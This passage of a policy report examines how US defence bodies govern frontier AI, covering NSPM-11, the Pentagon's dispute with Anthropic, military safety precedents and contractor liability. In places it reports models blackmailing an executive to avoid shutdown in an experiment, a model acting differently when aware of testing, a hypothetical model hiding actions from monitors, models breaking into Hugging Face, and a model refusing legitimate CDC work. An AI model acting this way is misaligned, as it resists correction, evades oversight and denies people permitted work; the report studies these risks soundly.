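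Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes these events as de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much closer to the administration's politics, reaches the same conclusion.

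They are probably right that a large developer would now hesitate to refuse a review. That makes the order stronger in practice than its text, at least for commercial models that worry officials. It also makes the system less predictable, since companies have no published rule for when the government will step in. Supporters saw the order as a reasonable beginning. Tess deBlanc-Knowles called it "a promising step" in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, though she expected problems carrying it out.

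In September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is voluntary too. In the same week Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Congress later attached duties to that definition, its wording would determine which models they covered.

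### Civilian oversight inside a defence agency

Executive Order 14409 brings civilian models before a defence agency, which in law makes it close to the opposite of a national security exemption. It is easily mistaken for an exemption because so much of it is classified, but it doesn't remove any of the developer's duties or move research into a defence programme. A company that gives the NSA a model to test must still give California its safety framework and the report due when the model is released.

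The arrangement also reverses the one at Fort Detrick, where a civilian health agency inspected a military laboratory and stopped its work. The NSA has advantages as a tester. It knows how foreign hackers operate, and developers can less easily train a model to pass a secret benchmark. A public benchmark might also show criminals which abilities to look for.

The order's weakness is a conflict of interest. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to probe the models for offensive as well as defensive uses, so an intelligence officer might want to use an ability that a safety reviewer would want to restrict. A civilian tester would not have the same conflict. The Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, already had agreements giving it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the order makes it only one of the bodies that the lead agencies consult.

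Secrecy can therefore hide the results of civilian safety tests even when no civilian work has moved. This resembles shielding, except that a commercial developer is still subject to state law and its customers' scrutiny. Neither would apply to a model the NSA built for itself. The order provides no review for such a model, because the framework is for developers who plan to release their models to others.

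### What NSPM-11 requires

A second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), sets the rules for the government's own use of AI. Trump signed it on 5 June, and it applies to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It is a substitute regime for work that the states cannot regulate and Congress has not regulated.

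The memorandum's main aim is faster adoption of AI. It criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and directs agencies to make the most advanced frontier models available to security staff without delay. But it requires that the technology be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A controllable system is one whose operation and outcomes people can monitor and correct. Agencies must test and verify systems, and within 120 days the NSA's director and the intelligence chiefs had to submit standard testing methods to the president's advisers. The memorandum also calls for a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money.

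Under the memorandum, commanders and agency heads remain responsible for how their staff use AI. They must respect the Constitution and privacy law, and may not use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. A separate policy for AI in national security systems was due within 90 days and should follow civilian agency rules as closely as appropriate. The memorandum also ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

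These requirements are more than symbolic, but they lack several things that the state laws require of companies. NSPM-11 sets no threshold for catastrophic risk and does not direct agencies to test for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. It defines "AI incident response", but none of its operative provisions uses the term or requires anyone to report an accident. Officials responsible for speeding up adoption also judge whether a system is safe enough, and nobody can enforce the memorandum in court.

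NSPM-11 also calls for consistency with civilian AI guidance only "to the extent appropriate", which is looser than the British Ministry of Defence's policy of matching the outcomes of civilian law. A classified annex, also due within 90 days, may contain stricter rules, but outsiders cannot assume it will.

### What replaced the 2024 memorandum

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25, President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum, "and associated guidance". That guidance included a framework that prohibited some uses of AI. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and they had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, the framework required risk assessments, testing and human oversight, though officials could waive these requirements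 in particular cases.

Rescinding the list did not make all those uses legal, because the Constitution and other statutes still apply. NSPM-11 also repeats some of the protections in general terms. But a ban on unlawful surveillance leaves agency lawyers to decide what is unlawful, which a specific prohibition would settle in advance. The published memorandum contains nothing like the old rule on nuclear decisions, which was the item on the list most closely connected with catastrophic risk.

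NSM-25 was an internal rule that a president could revoke, and its framework allowed exceptions, so its disappearance is weak evidence that agencies have become less careful. It is better evidence that executive rules used in place of a statute can change much faster than a statute, since Biden's lasted less than two years.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the replacement as a "decisive shift" from putting governance first to putting speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, criticizes the new text because it only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) instead treats the June order and the memorandum together as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a year in which the administration gave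 companies a fairly free hand.

The two readings are compatible, because the administration has become more cautious about what private companies release and has also told its own agencies to move faster.

### Vendors that restrict use

NSPM-11 is strictest about companies that might limit how the armed forces use a model, an issue the Pentagon and Anthropic have disputed since early 2026. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system that a mission depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

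An agency head may use a written waiver to keep buying from such a company for up to a year. The waiver resembles those in American environmental law, but its purpose is to let the agency keep a disfavoured supplier, and the agency head reports it to two presidential advisers instead of Congress.

The government has a good reason for these terms. A soldier cannot rely on a tool that its supplier might switch off during an operation, and an unannounced update could change how a system behaves in combat. But the terms could also delay a safety repair. Suppose a developer discovers, months after delivery, that its model hides some of its actions from the people monitoring it. The company might have committed in its safety framework to withdraw or retrain such a model. It would need the government's approval before doing this to the military copy, and an agency that found the model useful might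 hesitate to give it.

California's law would not necessarily help. It normally requires a large developer to follow its own framework or face a fine. But if the framework called for withdrawing the model and the federal contract forbade it, the company could not meet both obligations, and the state's would give way. A contract that let the company repair a dangerous fault after notifying the agency would avoid this conflict.

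### Bills in Congress

Several proposals would create federal duties where the executive order relies on cooperation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency, risk assessment and security testing. The Center for American Progress calls the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act early attempts to deal with the government's power to restrict models. The center wants any such power to be temporary and subject to disclosure and court review.

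A bill can leave out defence work without mentioning it. If a duty to test begins when a developer releases a model, it will not cover a model that an intelligence agency trains but does not release. An emergency power to suspend dangerous models would also do little about military ones if only the executive branch could use it, because officials would have to act against their own administration's programme.

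Whether Congress overrides state law may matter as much as any defence clause. California's act does not apply where federal law overrides it. A company that sells to the Pentagon must still assess its model for civilian uses, protect unreleased models from theft and report a fatal loss of control. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal statute that exempted defence suppliers altogether, even those duties would disappear for models built only for the military.

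## How much frontier AI work is inside defence programmes today?

Private companies train frontier AI models, and armed forces buy access to them. There is no public evidence that any defence ministry, intelligence agency or nuclear weapons agency has trained a frontier model itself. Defence bodies are more involved later, when finished models are adapted for military customers, tested and deployed.

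### Training

The American government owns at least one computer that could train a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, simulates nuclear weapons on 44,544 processors, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for AI. Running at a third of their theoretical peak, they would take about eleven weeks to reach the threshold, and the weapons simulations would have to stop in the meantime. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would occupy the whole machine for more than a year.

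Keeping pace with the companies would therefore take much more than one supercomputer, and defence budgets for AI are small by comparison.

| Date | Item | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ceiling of the Pentagon's contract for Maven, a system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets | Nearly $1.3 billion |
| June and July 2025 | Ceilings of Pentagon agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | $200 million each |
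| Fiscal year 2026 | Pentagon budget request for AI and autonomous systems, mostly drones | $13.4 billion |
| Early 2026 | Planned capital spending for the year by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Roughly $650 billion |

The spending ceilings on the four agreements with AI developers add up to about an eighth of one per cent of the companies' planned investment. This total overstates the agreements, because the department may spend less than the ceilings, and OpenAI's agreement began with a commitment of only about $2 million. The investment figure also overstates spending on AI training, because much of that investment serves ordinary cloud customers. Even allowing for both overstatements, the money for training is in the private sector.

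Defence bodies hold copies of models they did not train. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The laboratory then moved the machine to a classified network.

### Adaptation and testing

The clearest public account of how a military model differs from a civilian one comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers and delivers through other companies' platforms, since March 2025.

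Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human intentions, monitoring conversations, which sometimes lets it block harmful ones as they happen, and making customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor, which gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block conversations, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The military usage policy is also looser, and as of January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

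A practical reason for a separate version is that the commercial model can refuse government users' prompts. In 2025 it refused some from the CDC, a civilian health agency, and Anthropic and its partners had to arrange access that suited the agency's work. A weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency would run into such refusals more often.

After Anthropic hands over each new model, cloud companies and the department test it before approving it. They give it realistic tasks and compare its answers with those of people and other models. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise these tests. The department has tested models it could not have built, but outsiders do not know what it found or whether it looked for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

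Adaptation of frontier models may be moving further into classified settings. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to let companies train versions of their models on classified data in secure data centres. By September the department was deploying "military-tuned" frontier models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A government can do this kind of tuning, or pay for it, without a large budget or a visible new data centre.

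### Use

Most military use of frontier AI is probably office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial chatbots to about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors, and by February 2026 it had 1.1 million users. Maven, which the data company Palantir runs, had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. The published figures do not separate office work, which adds little catastrophic risk even with a million users, from uses such as connecting the same model to hacking tools, where even a small team could add a good deal.

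Some use is close to combat. The US military said that it used advanced AI tools in the 2026 war with Iran and that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Claude sorted and analysed intelligence as part of Maven, according to a BBC report relayed by the Korean news site inews24 (2026).

For a time, Claude was the only frontier model in wide use on the Pentagon's classified networks. In May 2026 the department announced agreements to supply those networks with products from several other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. In June it was still testing the replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

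### China and France

The Chinese armed forces also appear to adapt models that others have trained. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, from an early version of Llama, which the American company Meta lets anyone download. Reuters later found Chinese military tenders that named the commercial developer DeepSeek. Tenders show what a unit wants to buy, but not whether the product worked or how the unit used it. Companies are also less separate from the state than in the United States, because Chinese law requires organisations to assist with intelligence work. A Chinese company's training run could therefore serve the armed forces without a public contract.

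France keeps more of the hardware under state control. Its defence ministry has an AI agency with a classified supercomputer near Paris, and in January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral to run Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. The ministry has not said that it trains its own frontier models.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

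Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon were good until autumn 2025. The company had a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its government customers praised Claude's performance. Throughout this period, its contract terms prohibited use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

When the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

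Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human involvement, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to surveillance partly because the law was written before AI could assemble scattered data about millions of people, so a lawful use could still do what the law was meant to prevent. He said that the department, not companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

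The department held that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military force, and that no supplier should have a veto. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials could phone the company for an exception during an operation, which no commander would want to rely on. The government's lawyer told an appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government, objected to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

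On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods and services for national defence. Judge Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

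Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts.

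| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the law | Protecting sensitive defence computer systems | Protecting federal technology purchases more widely |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: order blocked for now | 8 April: designation left in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
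| Latest position | Government's appeal open in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court undecided on 20 November |

### Why the courts disagreed

The statute at issue in the San Francisco case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The department had first claimed that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during a war, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once it was deployed. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it had lost trust in Anthropic.

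Officials' conduct also undermined their case. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. The government later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber defence. Lin stressed the department was free to choose another supplier, but ruled that it could not impose a far broader punishment. She also struck down the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors.

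The Washington court gave the department more latitude. Its majority held that the second statute did not require a hostile motive, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that this reading could make ordinary licence terms a security risk. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress had meant the statute for deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

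The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic could not have caused this remotely, but a model can refuse a task because of its training, as the CDC had discovered. Refusals are a more persuasive reason for the government's concern than remote control, but any supplier's models can refuse tasks, and testing before use would find many of these refusals.

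The rulings allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems but leave Anthropic free to sell to civilian agencies, and to defence contractors for other work. Both results could change. In the San Francisco case, the government appealed the March order, and the appeals court paused that appeal to wait for the Washington decision, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In the Washington case, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

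The Pentagon had replaced Claude by early October. It missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into so many systems. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has an interest in saying so, since Palantir's product depended on Claude.

### What other suppliers accepted

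OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The parts it published allow use for "all lawful purposes". They bar OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. Days later, after public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances.

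In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He was describing a rival that had just taken his customer, and OpenAI's arrangement has one advantage over Anthropic's. OpenAI runs its own filters, which can stop some uses, while Anthropic's two prohibitions were only promises by the customer, and Anthropic could not see whether the customer kept them. But OpenAI's contractual prohibition on autonomous weapons is weaker, because the department can loosen it by changing its own policy.

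Press reports in February said that xAI had accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work. In April The Information reported that Google had done the same, in a contract that discouraged domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals and investors began calling defence AI start-ups after the ban. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

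Hegseth had correctly told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. When several companies sell similar models, a buyer as large as the Pentagon can replace one that insists on limits. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the Washington ruling now exposes companies to punishment for refusing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. NSPM-11's rules on suppliers that restrict use also discourage companies from insisting on limits.

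If a legislature exempts defence use from a safety statute, more uses become lawful, so an "all lawful uses" clause permits more. The supplier's terms may then be the only outside limit left, and Anthropic's lasted about five months after the department asked the company to remove them. Those terms were never a substitute for a safety law, because their two prohibitions covered particular uses and did not require the department to test for loss of control or report accidents.

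### Where the catastrophic risk sits

Most of today's catastrophic risk from frontier AI probably comes from companies. They train the models, hold the newest ones for months before anyone else gets access, and run them internally with broad permissions. Such work led to the July 2026 accident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Companies also serve the general public, so their models reach the largest number of people who might misuse them to make a weapon or attack a power grid.

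The defence share comes mainly from the use of AI models. A military copy of a model may refuse fewer requests, work alongside hacking tools or weapons, and face an enemy who is trying to deceive it. In the report's model of volume and hazard, defence has few units of activity, but each might be far more dangerous than an ordinary commercial one. Nobody outside the defence programmes can estimate that hazard well. A single bad decision, such as giving an AI model a role in launching nuclear weapons, could outweigh the difference in volume.

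Classification could hide a small state AI effort more easily than one meant to match the leading companies. The larger effort would be hard to conceal because it would need hundreds of thousands of scarce chips and many researchers whose colleagues would notice their absence. American intelligence budgets exceed $100 billion a year and the government publishes little more than the totals, so the cost of a model just above California's threshold would not stand out. The government could train such a model on its existing El Capitan supercomputer, without constructing a new building.

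Military use is much easier to hide. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or the risk scores its own monitor recorded, so Claude could already have malfunctioned seriously on a classified network without Anthropic knowing.

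## Would frontier AI be safer or more dangerous inside a defence programme?

Armed forces have operated submarines and nuclear weapons for decades with few disasters, so a defence programme might handle a frontier model more carefully than a company would. Whether that would make the model safer depends on what might go wrong. Military safety systems work best against hazards that engineers understand and can test for, and frontier models are hard to understand and test.

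### Submarines and nuclear weapons

In April 1963 the American submarine Thresher sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Investigators concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, which led to a loss of power. Ice then blocked the air lines to the ballast tanks, so the crew could not surface. By the end of the year the US Navy had set up a submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE.

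SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out or help a flooding submarine surface. For each part, the shipyard must keep evidence, such as a measurement or test result, that someone else can verify. The engineers who set technical standards and the safety auditors are independent of the manager responsible for cost and schedule. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has since lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification.

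Better submarine designs probably explain part of the improvement. The programme also relied on suppliers' honesty. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified strength tests on steel for Navy submarines before a colleague noticed the altered records.

Since 1968, designers of American nuclear weapons have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or crash. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. This was partly luck. When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, a single switch prevented one of its bombs from detonating.

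Engineers can estimate such odds for a bomb because they know which switches must close before it explodes, but nobody can yet list the internal steps that would lead a frontier model to do something dangerous. Submarines also stay in service for decades, which gives the Navy time to learn from each fault, while AI companies replace their models within months.

### What Sagan found in the archives

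The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the military's reputation for safety in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared two theories. The first is that an organisation can run hazardous technology almost without accidents if its leaders put safety first, install backups and learn from mistakes. The second, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that serious accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly, because small failures combine in ways nobody foresees.

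Sagan searched American records for near-accidents with nuclear weapons, many of them from the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962 a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, operators of a radar in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida, because a training tape was running just as a satellite came into view.

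The alarm system at Volk Field was a safety measure, but it created the danger. Sagan also found that units had reasons to hide errors from their superiors, and that senior commanders had apparently never learned of some serious incidents. Reviewers often blamed an individual and left the system unchanged.

None of these incidents ended in a nuclear explosion, which a defender of military safety can fairly count as a success. Sagan also did not compare the armed forces with a civilian body doing similar work. But his evidence on concealment is a problem for the first theory, because an organisation cannot learn from errors that its members hide. Outsiders discovered the live anthrax in Dugway's shipments, but few outsiders would be able to discover a fault in a classified AI model.

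### Directive 3000.09

Since 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has set requirements for autonomous weapons beyond the testing and legal review that other American weapons undergo. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its deployment, unless a specific exemption applies, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). One exemption covers supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, resist enemy manipulation and allow operators to stop them, according to a senator's letter to the defense secretary (Gallego, 2026).

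The directive leaves out much of what makes frontier AI dangerous. It does not apply to cyber tools, although a frontier model can break into computer networks. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* warns that officials still picture such a weapon as a drone or missile. Software that chooses targets for hundreds of drones could therefore escape review. CSIS gives this warning even though it wants the armed forces to adopt autonomy faster.

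The quality of the reviews is also unknown. The Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A measure in AGORA would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration.

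In June 2026 President Trump's NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reported that the update was still pending in late July, so the 2023 rules may not apply to the newest weapons. Regular updates make sense for a technology that changes this fast, but Gallego feared that a rushed one would shorten testing. He also pointed out that an enemy might trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. Commercial developers rarely face an opponent with that motive.

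The pressure to deploy autonomous weapons has grown quickly. CSIS reports that the Pentagon set up a group for autonomous warfare in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, then requested roughly $54 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Defense Secretary announced the command in September 2026 to address an acquisition system that was not keeping pace with technology. In May 2025, Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office by about half.

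Human control does not guarantee against error, because a commander can approve a mistake when every source agrees. Ray Ramos led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. When radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, he authorised fire, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos argues that people must still make lethal decisions in close combat because computers cannot judge intent, but he accepts that AI might have spotted the contradictions he missed. His account supports using AI to check a commander's decision.

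### Testing frontier models for military use

Khlaaf and West base their warning about lowered safety thresholds on a comparison with traditional safety engineering, which starts with a particular use and a tolerable failure rate. On one industrial scale, the strictest level allows a safety function to fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed. AI developers instead run "capabilities evaluations", which test what a model can do in general. Khlaaf and West contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and would never certify "vehicles" as a class.

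Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate generative AI. It used the general approach and ended with the creation of a new unit for rapid experimentation. They also cite Israel's use of AI models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, despite the models' poor accuracy in Arabic.

Khlaaf and West's argument is about methods, and they do not measure how often military models fail. Their doubts in early 2025 about what AI models can do have also held up poorly. Capabilities evaluations address dangers that older standards were not designed for, such as a model that helps someone make a pathogen, so a defence programme would need both these evaluations and tests against the older standards. But Khlaaf and West identify a real weakness in the case that AI would be safer in a defence programme, because the Navy's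 experience with submarines will not make AI safer unless the Pentagon applies comparable discipline to it.

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, examines misalignment, in which an AI system pursues an objective other than the intended one. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let an Iraqi missile through, killing 28 American soldiers. Engineers could trace that error to explicit instructions, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data, so there may be no faulty line of code to find. A misaligned model can also pass its tests because the wrong objective happens to produce the right answers.

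CNAS gives several reasons why misalignment may be more likely in defence. War produces situations unlike those in training, and enemies try to create more of them. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, but a military model must keep secrets, help to deceive enemies and support the use of force when someone with authority orders it. Teaching a model to deceive only on proper orders is harder than teaching it not to deceive. The most speculative reason CNAS gives is that models might be influenced by training on stories about military AI turning on its operators.

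CNAS's evidence comes from civilian models. In one experiment, Anthropic gave leading models control of email accounts at a simulated company, and they often blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. In another set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, and it behaved worse when researchers suppressed that awareness. CNAS acknowledges that critics found the blackmail scenario unrealistic and that models have behaved better in ordinary use than in experiments. It also notes that there has been little research on whether military settings make misalignment more likely. Its prediction about defence is therefore plausible, but nobody has tested it properly yet.

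In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon accepted some of this danger, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Congress has been more cautious. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard methods for assessing AI models, and requires intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them.

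### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the White House on national security law, calls military and intelligence AI a "double black box" because users often cannot see how a model reaches its answer and outsiders cannot see how a secret agency uses the model. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she argues that each kind of opacity makes the other worse. For example, an agency's lawyer may not understand why a model recommended a target, and a member of Congress may not know that a model was involved.

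Deeks still relies on the usual overseers of secret work, particularly Congress, executive branch lawyers, and inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within. She wants Congress to regulate high-risk national security AI through a law modelled on the rules for covert action, or at least to require reports. She also expects allies, American states and technology companies to restrain agencies to some extent, because agencies need their help.

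Patel (2025) doubts some of these checks in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book. Covert action laws require reports on individual operations, but a battlefield AI system may run all day, so Congress would have to decide which of its thousands of outputs to hear about. Patel also thinks companies are unlikely to restrain agencies, because the companies were lobbying for military AI and against regulation.

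Events since then have weakened several of the checks. Contrary to Patel's expectation, Anthropic tried to restrain the Pentagon, but it lost its place as a supplier. Patel also hoped to build greater transparency on the 2024 memorandum, with its yearly inventories of high-impact AI, but the memorandum no longer applies. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. Congress is probably the most important check left, because it still controls funding and its committees can demand classified briefings.

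Outsiders can see more at AI companies, though far from everything. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led it to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

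The review does little to reassure readers about Anthropic, but it lets outsiders see what the company claimed and why METR found the evidence weak. No defence programme has published a comparable risk report for a frontier model or let an independent evaluator criticise one in public. A classified programme could still hire such evaluators and give them security clearance. That would expose more faults to its managers, but the public would not know whether they had corrected them.

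### Who pays when a military model causes harm

A company that sells a dangerous product normally risks a lawsuit, which gives it a financial reason to look for defects. American law weakens that incentive for defence suppliers, but less than it first appears to.

Sovereign immunity protects the government itself. Congress has allowed people to sue federal agencies for negligence since 1946, but not over policy decisions, wartime combat or injuries abroad. Under the Feres doctrine, from a 1950 Supreme Court case, service members also cannot sue the government for injuries connected with their service. These rules reduce an agency's incentive to demand safe equipment. On their own, they would increase the manufacturer's incentive to provide it, because an injured soldier's family could sue only the manufacturer. In 1977 the Supreme Court also stopped manufacturers from passing the cost of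 such claims back to the government.

Under the government contractor defence, a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The Supreme Court adopted this rule by five votes to four in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). The case arose from a 1983 accident in which a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut.

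A developer that sells the Pentagon a standard commercial AI model would struggle to meet the first condition. The court explained that if the government orders a stock helicopter by model number, it has no particular interest in how the hatch opens. A custom military AI model has a better chance, since officials might approve its training data and the requests it should accept. But nobody can write a precise specification for everything a neural network will do. The defence therefore gives suppliers a reason to get officials to approve as many details as possible.

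The duty to warn gives a supplier a strong reason to disclose the dangers it has found, but a supplier that never looks for dangers has none to disclose.

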